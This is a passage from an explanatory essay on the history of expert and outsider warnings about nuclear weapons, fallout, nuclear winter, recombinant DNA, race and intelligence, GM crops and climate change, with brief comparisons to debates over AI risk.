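In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory tried official channels. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but they made several forecasts and proposed demonstrating the bomb to the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan.

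| Forecast, June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead | The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 |
| In ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT | The first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful |
| The first bombs might not break Japan's will to resist | Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed |
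| A surprise attack could ruin the chance of international control | No agreement on control followed, but nobody knows whether a demonstration would have produced one |

The Chicago scientists predicted the politics of Soviet catch-up well but badly underestimated the weapon they were helping to build, perhaps because secrecy rules kept them from knowing much about the design work at Los Alamos.

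The government had asked four other physicists for advice, and they disagreed with the Chicago group. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They too said they had no special competence in political and military problems. Three of the four had Nobel Prizes, and so did James Franck (La Radioactivité, *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*). Lack of eminence therefore can't explain why Franck's group failed, and officials could find distinguished specialists to support either course.

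On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that were public and detailed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held the petition until August. An assistant in the War Department then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

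Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard but found none. Szilard's reputation gave him some protection, whereas many junior signers later failed to get security clearance. Szilard's fame had not changed the policy, and he could not use it to rouse the public because the public did not know the bomb existed. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel argues that politicians are more likely to listen when the public is engaged, and he gives the 1963 test ban as one example.

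### From a manifesto to the Pugwash conferences

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of the danger of such bombs in a BBC broadcast. He had no training in weapons and relied on what scientists and military strategists had told him.

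The broadcast was so popular that Bertrand Russell decided to gather signatures from eminent scientists with differing politics. Einstein signed in his last days. Russell feared a "damp squib" when he launched the text in London on 9 July 1955, but the press was intensely interested, according to Pugwash's *Bertand Russell, Joseph Rotblat* (1955). McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* credits Einstein's name with increasing the text's immediate impact.

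Nine of the eleven signatories already had Nobel Prizes, but Joseph Rotblat, who did not, had the most relevant expertise. He was a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and left the project in 1944. As he recalls in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, he had since analysed the fallout from the Bikini test and deduced how that bomb worked.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race, but added that no expert called the worst outcome certain. It also said that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as Hiroshima's was now possible, and the Soviet Union exploded an even larger one in 1961. Later research has given little support to the idea that fallout alone could kill everyone.

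A third claim in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", was more doubtful because it exaggerated how much specialists agreed. The fear among them was real, but Edward Teller, who did as much as anyone to make the hydrogen bomb work, wanted more tests and thought shelters could save most Americans in a war. Some of the scientists Bertrand Russell approached had refused to sign.

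The Russell-Einstein Manifesto began by calling for scientists to meet. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for a conference in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. McMaster University counts 22 participants, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one scientist from China. They split into groups on radiation, arms control and the responsibilities of scientists, and chose a committee to arrange further meetings. The organisers used a rich outsider's money to let specialists talk in private, as did the organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI.

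Because they met in private, Soviet and Western scientists could look for technical answers without committing their governments. In 1962, for example, scientists from both sides proposed sealed, automatic instruments that could detect underground nuclear tests. The governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground.

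McMaster University credits Pugwash with a "crucial role" in the treaty. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a literature review commissioned by Open Philanthropy found relatively strong evidence for this and for a similar role in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In the review itself, *Pugwash literature review*, Rubinson (2019) is more guarded about the state of the research and lists the private nature of the conferences among the obstacles to studying them. Privacy made frank discussion possible, but it also makes it hard to trace an idea from a conference to a government.

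### Pauling and the casualties of fallout

Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on how atoms bond. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests from more than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries. The signers argued that every test added radiation that would harm people's health and cause more children to be born with serious defects.

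One of the main worries was strontium-90, a radioactive element that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk and lodges in children's bones. The dose to each person was tiny, so the total harm depended on whether tiny doses do any damage. Pauling assumed that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. In 1957 he estimated that the tests so far would kill about 10,000 people through leukaemia, or about one in 300,000 of the world's population at the time.

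Teller debated Pauling on television in February 1958. Teller argued that the effect of fallout was too small to measure, if it existed at all, and compared the danger with being an ounce overweight. Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, also said that the risk was very small compared with others that people accept. Libby was a chemist who had invented radiocarbon dating, so he was a specialist in measuring radioactivity, but none of the three men specialized in what radiation does to the body.

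Later estimates partly support both sides. In 2006 researchers at the US National Cancer Institute calculated that fallout from all atmospheric tests might eventually cause about 1,800 leukaemia deaths in the United States, and a larger number of other cancers. Pauling's worldwide figure for leukaemia seems roughly the right size. But the researchers expected about 1.5 million leukaemia deaths from all causes in that population, so fallout would account for about one in 800. Teller was right that nobody could pick out such a small increase in the death statistics.

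Both camps also made mistakes. Libby expected debris to stay in the stratosphere for five to ten years and lose some of its radioactivity there, but measurements showed that much of it came down sooner. Pauling's forecasts of inherited defects look too high, since studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear increase in such defects. The assumption that risk is proportional to dose is still standard, though nobody has proved it at doses as low as those from fallout.

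Pauling suffered serious consequences for the campaign. He gave up the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology in 1958, under pressure from trustees. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him gather signatures, and he risked jail by refusing. The Nobel Committee announced his Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the test ban took effect, and *Life* magazine called the award an insult from Norway.

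Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear testing was only one of several pressures behind the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and scientists in St Louis had been collecting children's milk teeth to measure their strontium-90. The teeth gave parents evidence that did not depend on trusting Pauling or Edward Teller. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

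Pauling's success on fallout did not make him reliable on other subjects. From 1970 he told the public that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds, and later that they could help people with cancer. Clinical trials supported neither claim. Anyone who trusted him on vitamin C because of his fallout campaign or his two Nobel Prizes would have been misled.

### Sagan and nuclear winter

The idea of nuclear winter also came from specialists. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning forests and cities would darken the sky after a nuclear war. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years.

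In a paper, Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues calculated that several thousand megatons of explosions could lower inland temperatures to between –15 and –25 °C. Sagan had studied how dust cools the surface of Mars, so he was much closer to a specialist on this claim than Pauling had been on leukaemia. But he was an outsider on how cities burn and on military strategy.

Carl Sagan, an astronomer and television star, announced that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers, on 30 October 1983. He and his colleagues had shown their work to about 100 scientists for criticism that spring, but *Parade* readers could not look up the calculation until the paper appeared in *Science* almost eight weeks later. By 1985, President Reagan was telling *The New York Times* that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have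 no winner.

The model behind the paper left out oceans, winds and seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research described results from a three-dimensional model in which the oceans kept the land warmer and rain removed some of the smoke, making the cooling less than half as severe. They called the probability of the original global apocalypse "vanishingly low", though they still thought failed harvests could kill huge numbers of people. In 1990 Sagan's own group accepted that temperatures would drop less than it had first estimated.

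The theory of nuclear winter got a partial test in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that January that smoke from such fires might reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt harvests in South Asia. The smoke blackened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the region by several degrees, but little of it rose high enough to spread, and it did not disrupt Asian harvests. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. The failed forecast is weaker evidence against nuclear winter than critics suggest, because a burning city might send smoke much higher than scattered wells do. But it showed that he had been too confident about how high smoke would rise, and the whole theory depends on that step.

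Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world, but still disagree about how much would get there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally expect much less. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of recent models, reports that cooling would start within weeks and temperatures would be lowest two or three years after the war.

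Ross sides with the universities and attributes the split to the laboratories' interest in weapons. The laboratories did have that interest, but it cannot explain the whole history, since Thompson and Schneider worked at a civilian centre.

Congress asked the National Academies to review the science, and they published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report sets out four scenarios, from a single warhead to 2,000, but the committee ran no models of its own, did not say how much cooling each scenario would cause, and left out fallout. The committee criticised earlier studies for assuming that arsenals held tens of thousands of warheads, far more than exist now, and that countries would fire everything they had. It thought they would more likely fire about half.

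The greatest uncertainties concern fires and human behaviour, such as how much of a modern city would burn, how black the smoke would be and how people would share food afterwards. The committee noted that uncertainty accumulates at each step. Sagan's warning that nuclear war could wreck the climate is still credible more than forty years after the *Parade* article, but his original temperature estimates are not.

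### Attention and accuracy

All three men drew attention to a specialist's idea, but the public's beliefs could become more accurate only if somebody checked the idea and people heard the result. The claims about fallout met both conditions better than those about nuclear winter did. Scientists could measure strontium-90 in milk and teeth, and newspapers reported the figures while governments were still arguing about nuclear tests. Millions of *Parade* readers saw the claims about nuclear winter, but Thompson and Schneider published their correction in *Foreign Affairs*, a policy journal with a tiny fraction of that audience. Someone who read only the *Parade* article would have gone on believing a figure that the researchers had abandoned.

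Pauling gave the worldwide death toll from fallout and Teller gave the risk to one person, so each could sound as if he had refuted the other. Someone who heard that fallout might kill 10,000 people and that each person's risk was one in 300,000 would have understood the danger better than someone who heard only one of the men.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Scientists' warnings about AI are most like the 1939 letter in their motive. In both cases, fear of a dangerous technology led people to develop it. Szilard and Einstein wanted America to study the bomb because Germany might build it first. In 2015, Sam Altman similarly wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first.

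The evidence about nuclear weapons was very different from the evidence about superintelligent AI. By the time of the manifesto and Pauling's petition, hydrogen bombs existed and Rotblat and Libby had samples of the fallout. Teller and Pauling disagreed about the effect of small doses of radiation, but not about whether the weapon worked. Superintelligent AI does not yet exist, and specialists disagree about whether people could control it. The Nobel laureates who signed the Rome Declaration in 2026 put the two dangers side by side, although physicists understand a nuclear explosion far better than anyone understands how a superintelligent machine would behave.

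In 1939, physicists already knew they had to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that it would need kilograms rather than tons. Their figure was too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the weapon. No comparable calculation can show whether a future AI will pursue the goals its designers intended.

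Nuclear winter is a closer parallel to AI risk, because it is a catastrophe that nobody has observed and predicting it depends on a long chain of uncertain steps. But researchers can test some of those steps by studying volcanoes, wildfires and burning oil wells. AI researchers can experiment on existing systems too, but they have no established laws comparable to those of physics for predicting how a much more capable system would behave.

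## What happened when scientists and outsiders argued over genetics?

The biologists who learned to splice genes in the early 1970s gave the first public warning about their own experiments, whereas the famous scientists in the nuclear debates spread warnings that rested largely on other people's research. Outsiders began two other disputes over genetics. William Shockley, a physicist, used the fame of his Nobel Prize to campaign on race and intelligence. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates, none of them a plant biologist, defended genetically modified crops.

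### The researchers who stopped their own experiments

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a telephone call in June 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a young microbiologist, rang to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

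Three years later the technique was much easier. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA in bacteria. Researchers around the world complied, though the eleven signatories gave no probability of harm and wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

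In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk, using four levels that ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and researchers would not clone DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

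The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that precautions be strictest at first and change with the evidence. It conceded that many of the hazards might turn out "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". Four or five people voted against the draft statement, including the Nobel laureates Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, although Watson had signed the 1974 letter. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, adopted the draft as interim rules.

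These specialists were partly outsiders on the danger they described. They knew how to join DNA, but judging whether an altered bacterium could start an epidemic required expertise in infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. According to Fredrickson, they sheepishly admitted that they had probably all had too little experience.

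### Nobel laureates on both sides

Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Francis Crick find its structure, thought the precautions didn't address the main problem. In 1976 he warned that the experiments were irreversible and compared them with splitting the atom (forum, 2015). Time's *Doomsday* quotes him asking what right a few scientists had to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years".

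George Wald, a Harvard biologist, had won his Nobel Prize for work on the chemistry of vision. The Harvard Crimson reported that his speech against the Vietnam War had attracted activists who wanted a public figure on their side. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976), Wald argued that evolution takes millions of years to establish one small change in a protein, whereas researchers could now move whole genes between distant species overnight. Biologists later learned that genes also move between species in nature, which weakened this argument.

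His practical objections were better. He pointed out that ants infested his own laboratory building, although the rules required insect control at every level. He also cited 423 infections and three deaths over 25 years at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory with very careful containment. These figures showed that containment could fail, but they didn't show that recombinant bacteria would make anyone ill, because researchers at Fort Detrick worked with organisms already known to infect people.

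In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, read in a local newspaper that Harvard was planning a recombinant DNA laboratory at the second-highest level of containment. He knew little biology but had fought the university for years. He convened hearings and asked whether such work belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities. Time reported that Wald and his wife, the biologist Ruth Hubbard, encouraged him. A magazine printed an article by Wald with letters on the subject from three other Nobel laureates, Lederberg, Howard Temin and Arthur Kornberg. In *The Nobel Letters*, Lederberg (1976) defended the research. Vellucci could not have settled the matter by comparing the number of laureates on each side, and none of the four specialized in epidemics.

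The city council halted the work for three months and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the board recommended accepting the NIH rules and adding restrictions and health monitoring. The council then passed an ordinance that also banned experiments needing the highest level of containment. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and since won a Nobel Prize, complained to his university that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed.

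The ordinance did not drive the biotechnology industry away. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because the city already had rules, while nobody could predict what neighbouring cities would do. Scheffler counts 90 communities around Boston that had passed such rules by 2024. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules probably explain only part of the cluster's growth.

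### A smaller danger than they feared, and one they left out

Researchers who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. NIH scientists also gave mice weakened *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and reported in 1979 that the mice did not become infected.

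Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that researchers had since done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Both had helped raise the alarm, and Maxine Singer had helped to organise Asilomar, so they were admitting that the colleagues who saw no risk had been right. The early experiments took place under strict precautions, so their safety proves little about the risk, but by 1995 most of the work was unregulated and good high schools taught it.

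Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the controversy, argues against judging the 1975 decision by what happened afterwards. Caution about a 2% chance of an epidemic can be sensible even if no epidemic follows. The specialists had also stated their uncertainty and planned to revise the rules, so a member of the public who believed exactly what they wrote would have been reasonably well calibrated.

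The alarm made the scientists miserable for a while. Berg described the affair to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous", and Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. But Congress never passed a law to restrict the research, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. The warning turned out to be mostly wrong, and molecular biology lost some time and goodwill over it but kept its standing.

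The conference paid less attention to deliberate misuse. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson was absent. Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have explained that threat. The treaty banning such weapons came into force a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was already building a secret programme to make weapons using genetic engineering.

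### Were ethics and the public wrongly left out?

Berg chose the final list of participants himself. During the meeting, a left-wing group called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. Biologists had written the letter, but the conference did not formally discuss it. The group's *Gene Implantation* argued for a slow approach on the grounds that benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20, although patients who died while waiting would not receive them.

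The historian Charles Weiner complained that the organisers had left out human genetic engineering and possible abuses, so that the meeting was about "the means, not the ends". GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quoted him approvingly before the meeting's fiftieth anniversary.

Berg and Singer replied to such criticism that they had left ethics out on purpose, because they had only a few days, the safety of laboratory workers and the public was urgent, and applications to people were still speculative. This is a fair defence of the agenda, but it does not explain why experts alone should have decided how much risk the public would bear. The organisers did invite lawyers, who warned that the public would insist on having a say. They also invited 16 journalists, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

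*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' independence for a while but eventually produces "reactive distrust". Events near Boston partly support this. In 1981 an alderman in Somerville, next to Cambridge, asked company scientists how they thought residents felt about work that had frightened experts a few years earlier. But his question suggests that some of the distrust came from the experts' original warning, and a more open conference might not have prevented it. In Cambridge, where residents had helped write the rules, nobody came to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982, though the company was also promising jobs and tax revenue.

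### Shockley and the Nobel Prize as a credential

Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor. From the mid-1960s he argued that Black Americans scored lower on intelligence tests mainly because of their genes, and that the nation's intelligence would decline because less intelligent people had more children. He had no record of research in genetics or psychology.

In November 1965, *U.S. News & World Report* headlined its interview with William Shockley as one with "a Nobel Prize-winning scientist", without naming his field. But *Racial Studies* (1967), published in *Science*, stated at the start that he had won for work on transistors. Lederberg and other Stanford geneticists wrote that they would normally have ignored such an argument. They answered because Shockley was a laureate and a colleague, and their silence might have looked like agreement.

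Shockley belonged to the National Academy of Sciences and used its meetings to ask for more research. In 1967 he proposed studying disadvantaged children who had been adopted, to separate the effects of heredity and upbringing. The Academy answered that there was no scientific basis for saying whether substantial hereditary differences in intelligence existed between Black and white Americans. According to Science in Christian Perspective, scientists rejected his crash programme of research as not feasible and unlikely to settle anything. Some of his opponents still considered heredity and intelligence a legitimate subject to study.

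The Genetics Society of America took a similar position in a 1976 resolution. Serpico (2021), in *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy*, finds that the resolution had surprisingly little influence, though many had expected it to settle the controversy. The society had planned press conferences and publication in several journals but printed the final text only in its own journal, *Genetics*, while Shockley's claims had reached a mass-circulation magazine.

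Deferring to geneticists about race would not always have been wise. Provine (1986), in *Geneticists and Race*, shows that in the first quarter of the twentieth century most geneticists believed that there were important hereditary mental differences between races and that marriage between very different races was harmful. By 1967 they were better informed and much more cautious.

Later evidence went against Shockley. Average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling and health. This rise could have hidden a small genetic decline, but it contradicts his claim that the population was growing less capable. The gap between Black and white Americans' scores also narrowed after 1970, much too quickly for genetic change to be the reason.

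William Shockley's Nobel Prize got him attention but did not persuade specialists. His opponents also drew attention to him. *Science in Christian Perspective* doubted that he would have become so well known if shouting students had not broken up some of his lectures and universities had not cancelled others. By his death in 1989, many people knew him better for his views on race than for the transistor. He probably also made it harder to study the genetics of intelligence without suspicion, though the psychologist Arthur Jensen published similar views in 1969 and nobody can separate the two men's effects.

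### The laureates' letter on modified crops

On 30 June 2016, 108 Nobel laureates, about a third of those alive, accused the environmental group Greenpeace of misrepresenting the risks and benefits of genetically modified crops. *Nobel winners slam Greenpeace on GMO crops* (2016) reports that they wrote that nobody had ever confirmed a case of the crops harming human health. They particularly defended Golden Rice, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A.

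Twenty-five signatories of the letter had won the physics prize, according to Physics Today's *More than 100 Nobel laureates call for end to opposition of GMOs* (2016), and others had won for literature or peace. The organiser was Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist who worked for a company that sells laboratory enzymes. He acknowledged that neither he nor any other signatory was a plant biologist (The Wire, 2016). He told World Grain that several plant biologists had declined to sign because they did not want their industry links to "taint" the letter. Their absence made the signatories look more independent but less expert.

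Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist, called the complaint about expertise "ridiculous" because Roberts and other organisers were leading molecular biologists (Sustainable Brands). His point holds for the safety of inserting a gene, but the laureates also blamed Greenpeace for delaying Golden Rice, and judging that claim takes knowledge of rice breeding and Asian farming. Greenpeace replied that the rice had "failed as a solution" (EcoWatch), and the institute developing it said that it still had to show whether the rice improved people's nutrition. More than 2,100 people in plant science had signed a separate statement supporting the technology, and their signatures were better evidence about the crops' safety than those of 25 physicists.

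Nobody seems to have measured what the laureates' letter achieved. Greenpeace did not change its position. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace and others petitioned against it. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who thought genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39% a few weeks before the letter to 49% in 2018. The letter did not prevent this rise, though the rise might have been larger without it.

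Scientists may have struggled to persuade the strongest opponents of genetically modified foods partly because those opponents saw no need for their help. In 2019 Philip Fernbach, who studies consumer behaviour, and his colleagues asked Americans how well they understood these foods, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The strongest opponents scored lowest on the test but rated their own understanding highest. The researchers found a similar pattern in France and Germany. They suggest that people who overestimate their knowledge have little reason to learn more or listen to experts. The surveys cannot establish whether overconfidence leads to opposition, since opposing a technology may also make people more confident that they understand it.

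### Asilomar again, this time for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference on AI two years earlier, brought AI researchers to Asilomar. They endorsed 23 principles, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Unlike the biologists' meeting there in 1975, this one had ethics on its agenda. The institute lists experts in economics, law, ethics and philosophy among the participants, and the astronomer Martin Rees was among the speakers or panellists, according to CSER (2017). But like the biologists' meeting, the 2017 meeting was by invitation only, a practice that Science for the People had criticised.

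| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | AI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Precautions for each type of experiment | 23 general principles |
| Enforcement | NIH, through its grants | None |
| Who did the work | A dozen or so laboratories | Many universities and companies |
| Testing the danger | Possible within a few years | Possible only for existing systems |

The bioethicist Hank Greely puts the number of laboratories at a dozen (Medical Xpress, 2022). With so few, most of them dependent on public grants, a request for restraint could work. But the NIH rules did not bind private companies, and towns around Boston had to write their own. Companies were already doing much of the leading AI research in 2017, so the field had more in common with the biotechnology industry of the 1980s than with the laboratories of 1975. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes the principles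 as formative for later work on AI ethics, which may be true, but they did not stop the commercial race that followed ChatGPT.

For the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference in February 2025, about 300 people met to discuss biotechnology, with AI on the programme (Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*). The organisers invited a broader group than Paul Berg had in 1975, including many young researchers. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did the work in 1975 that they could more or less control it. He thought the stakes were much higher now, and that researchers should no longer decide alone how science moves forward.

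## What does the climate debate show about credentialed outsiders who dispute specialists?

Einstein, Pauling and Sagan used their fame to spread alarms that specialists had raised. In the climate debate, several distinguished physicists speaking outside their fields told the public that the specialists were wrong. The physicists' claims are now old enough to check. Climate researchers responded partly by counting how many specialists agreed with each other, and social scientists have tested how the public responds to such counts.

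### Three physicists at the Marshall Institute

Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, in 1984 to defend President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. According to *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, Weart and colleagues, 2011), this already put them at odds with a widespread consensus among physicists that the shield could not work. At the end of the decade, they turned to the climate.

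Seitz was a pioneer of solid-state physics and a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Jastrow, an astrophysicist, had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which became a leading centre of climate modelling under his successor, James Hansen. Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist, had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Jastrow and Nierenberg had run institutes that studied the climate, so they were much closer to the subject than Shockley was to genetics, but none of the three had built his reputation in climate research.

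In 1989 they published a report that blamed the sun for much of the past century's warming. They expected the sun to weaken in the next century and thought this might offset the effect of carbon dioxide. The institute presented the argument to White House staff. The sun became slightly less active after 2008, but the world has warmed by more than half a degree Celsius since the report came out.

In a 1996 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, Seitz accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the United Nations body that reviews climate research) and one of its authors, Ben Santer, of corruption and deception, according to *The role of Fred Seitz* (2015). Santer had changed a chapter after a meeting of the panel, but he did so to answer comments from governments and reviewers, as the rules required. Seitz had taken no part in the work, and he could not tell from his knowledge of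 physics whether Santer had followed the rules. But his former post at the Academy made the accusation sound authoritative.

### Disputed motives

The best-known explanation comes from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. NYU's *Merchants of Doubt* summarises their account, in which a small network of physicists who feared that regulation would lead to socialism adopted the tobacco industry's strategy of keeping scientific doubts alive. From 1979 to 1985, Seitz directed a programme that gave scientists $45 million from the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds for research that might help defend the company's products in court, according to extracts from the book in Eliason's *Merchants of Doubt*.

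The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed the physicists Seitz and Nierenberg, argued that they were also defending their elite position in a society that had become less willing to defer to physicists (Pielke, 2008, *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen*). Henderson (2014), in *Raising the Alarm*, traces climate denial to around 1970, when leading American scientists looked for a middle ground between environmentalists who predicted doom and people who saw no danger.

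Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, called the book "a prosecutor's case, and a convincing one" in Hamblin and colleagues' roundtable, but he thought it left out much of the background. American physicists had been splitting into left and right since the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s. Fallout, missile defence and the Vietnam War deepened the split, and environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power probably turned the physicists in the book against them.

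The sharpest reply concerned a 1983 report on carbon dioxide that Nierenberg's committee wrote for the National Academy of Sciences. In a 2008 paper, Oreskes, Conway and a co-author had accused him of rewriting its conclusions to play down other members' concerns. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, answered that the whole committee had agreed on the conclusions. They also showed that other scientists of the time were just as cautious about policy. In 1979, for example, a group of defence advisers predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2–3 °C but thought it too early for far-reaching action. Nicolas Nierenberg was defending his father, but the documents support him on this point. Weart still thought the summary had made the science seem less alarming, but accepted that nobody could prove the elder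 Nierenberg had distorted it deliberately.

Members of the founders' small group disputed specialists' findings on cigarettes, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate, and each time their conclusion favoured less regulation. Nobody is a specialist in all four subjects. A listener who knew no chemistry or meteorology, and had no view on the founders' motives, could still have noticed the pattern and trusted them less.

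### Laureates and balanced reporting

When the Marshall Institute closed in 2015, the Princeton physicist William Happer helped found a successor, the CO2 Coalition. His research on how atoms interact with light is relevant to how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but not to how oceans and clouds respond. In Princeton's alumni magazine in 2010, he compared the consensus on climate change to Nazi propaganda, according to *Princeton Climate Scientists Tried to Ignore a Campus Skeptic* (Parry, 2019). He joined President Trump's National Security Council staff in 2018.

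John Clauser, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments on quantum entanglement, joined the coalition's board in 2023 and announced that there was no climate crisis. He argued that climate models treat clouds wrongly. Clouds are a major source of uncertainty in the models, but Clauser had no record of climate research, and that uncertainty could mean more warming as well as less.

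Ivar Giaever shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on how electrons tunnel through thin barriers in superconductors. In 2011 he resigned from the American Physical Society because it had called the evidence for global warming incontrovertible. At a meeting of laureates the next year, he said he had spent perhaps half a day reading about the subject on Google, so his listeners could tell that he had little basis for disputing the specialists.

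Most laureates who took a public position sided with the specialists. In 2015, 36 of them signed a declaration at the same annual meeting in favour of cutting emissions, and the total later reached 76. They wrote that they were not climate experts and referred readers to the assessments of people who were. Yet The American Mind's *Manufacturing Consensus on Climate Change* (2024) argued against the consensus by listing prominent sceptics, including Seitz and Nierenberg, with their posts and honours.

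*Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard theory of persuasion to explain why such lists work. People examine an argument closely only if they have the motivation and the knowledge. Most people lack the knowledge to judge climate science, so they rely on cues such as who is speaking.

Newspapers made those cues harder to use. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, and found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. Reporters were following a rule of fairness that works well for political disputes, but here it made a small minority of scientists look like half of them. The psychologist Derek Koehler later found in experiments that quoting one expert from each side made it harder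 for people to tell how far experts agreed, even when he gave them the exact numbers. Stecuła and colleagues report that climate coverage has since improved.

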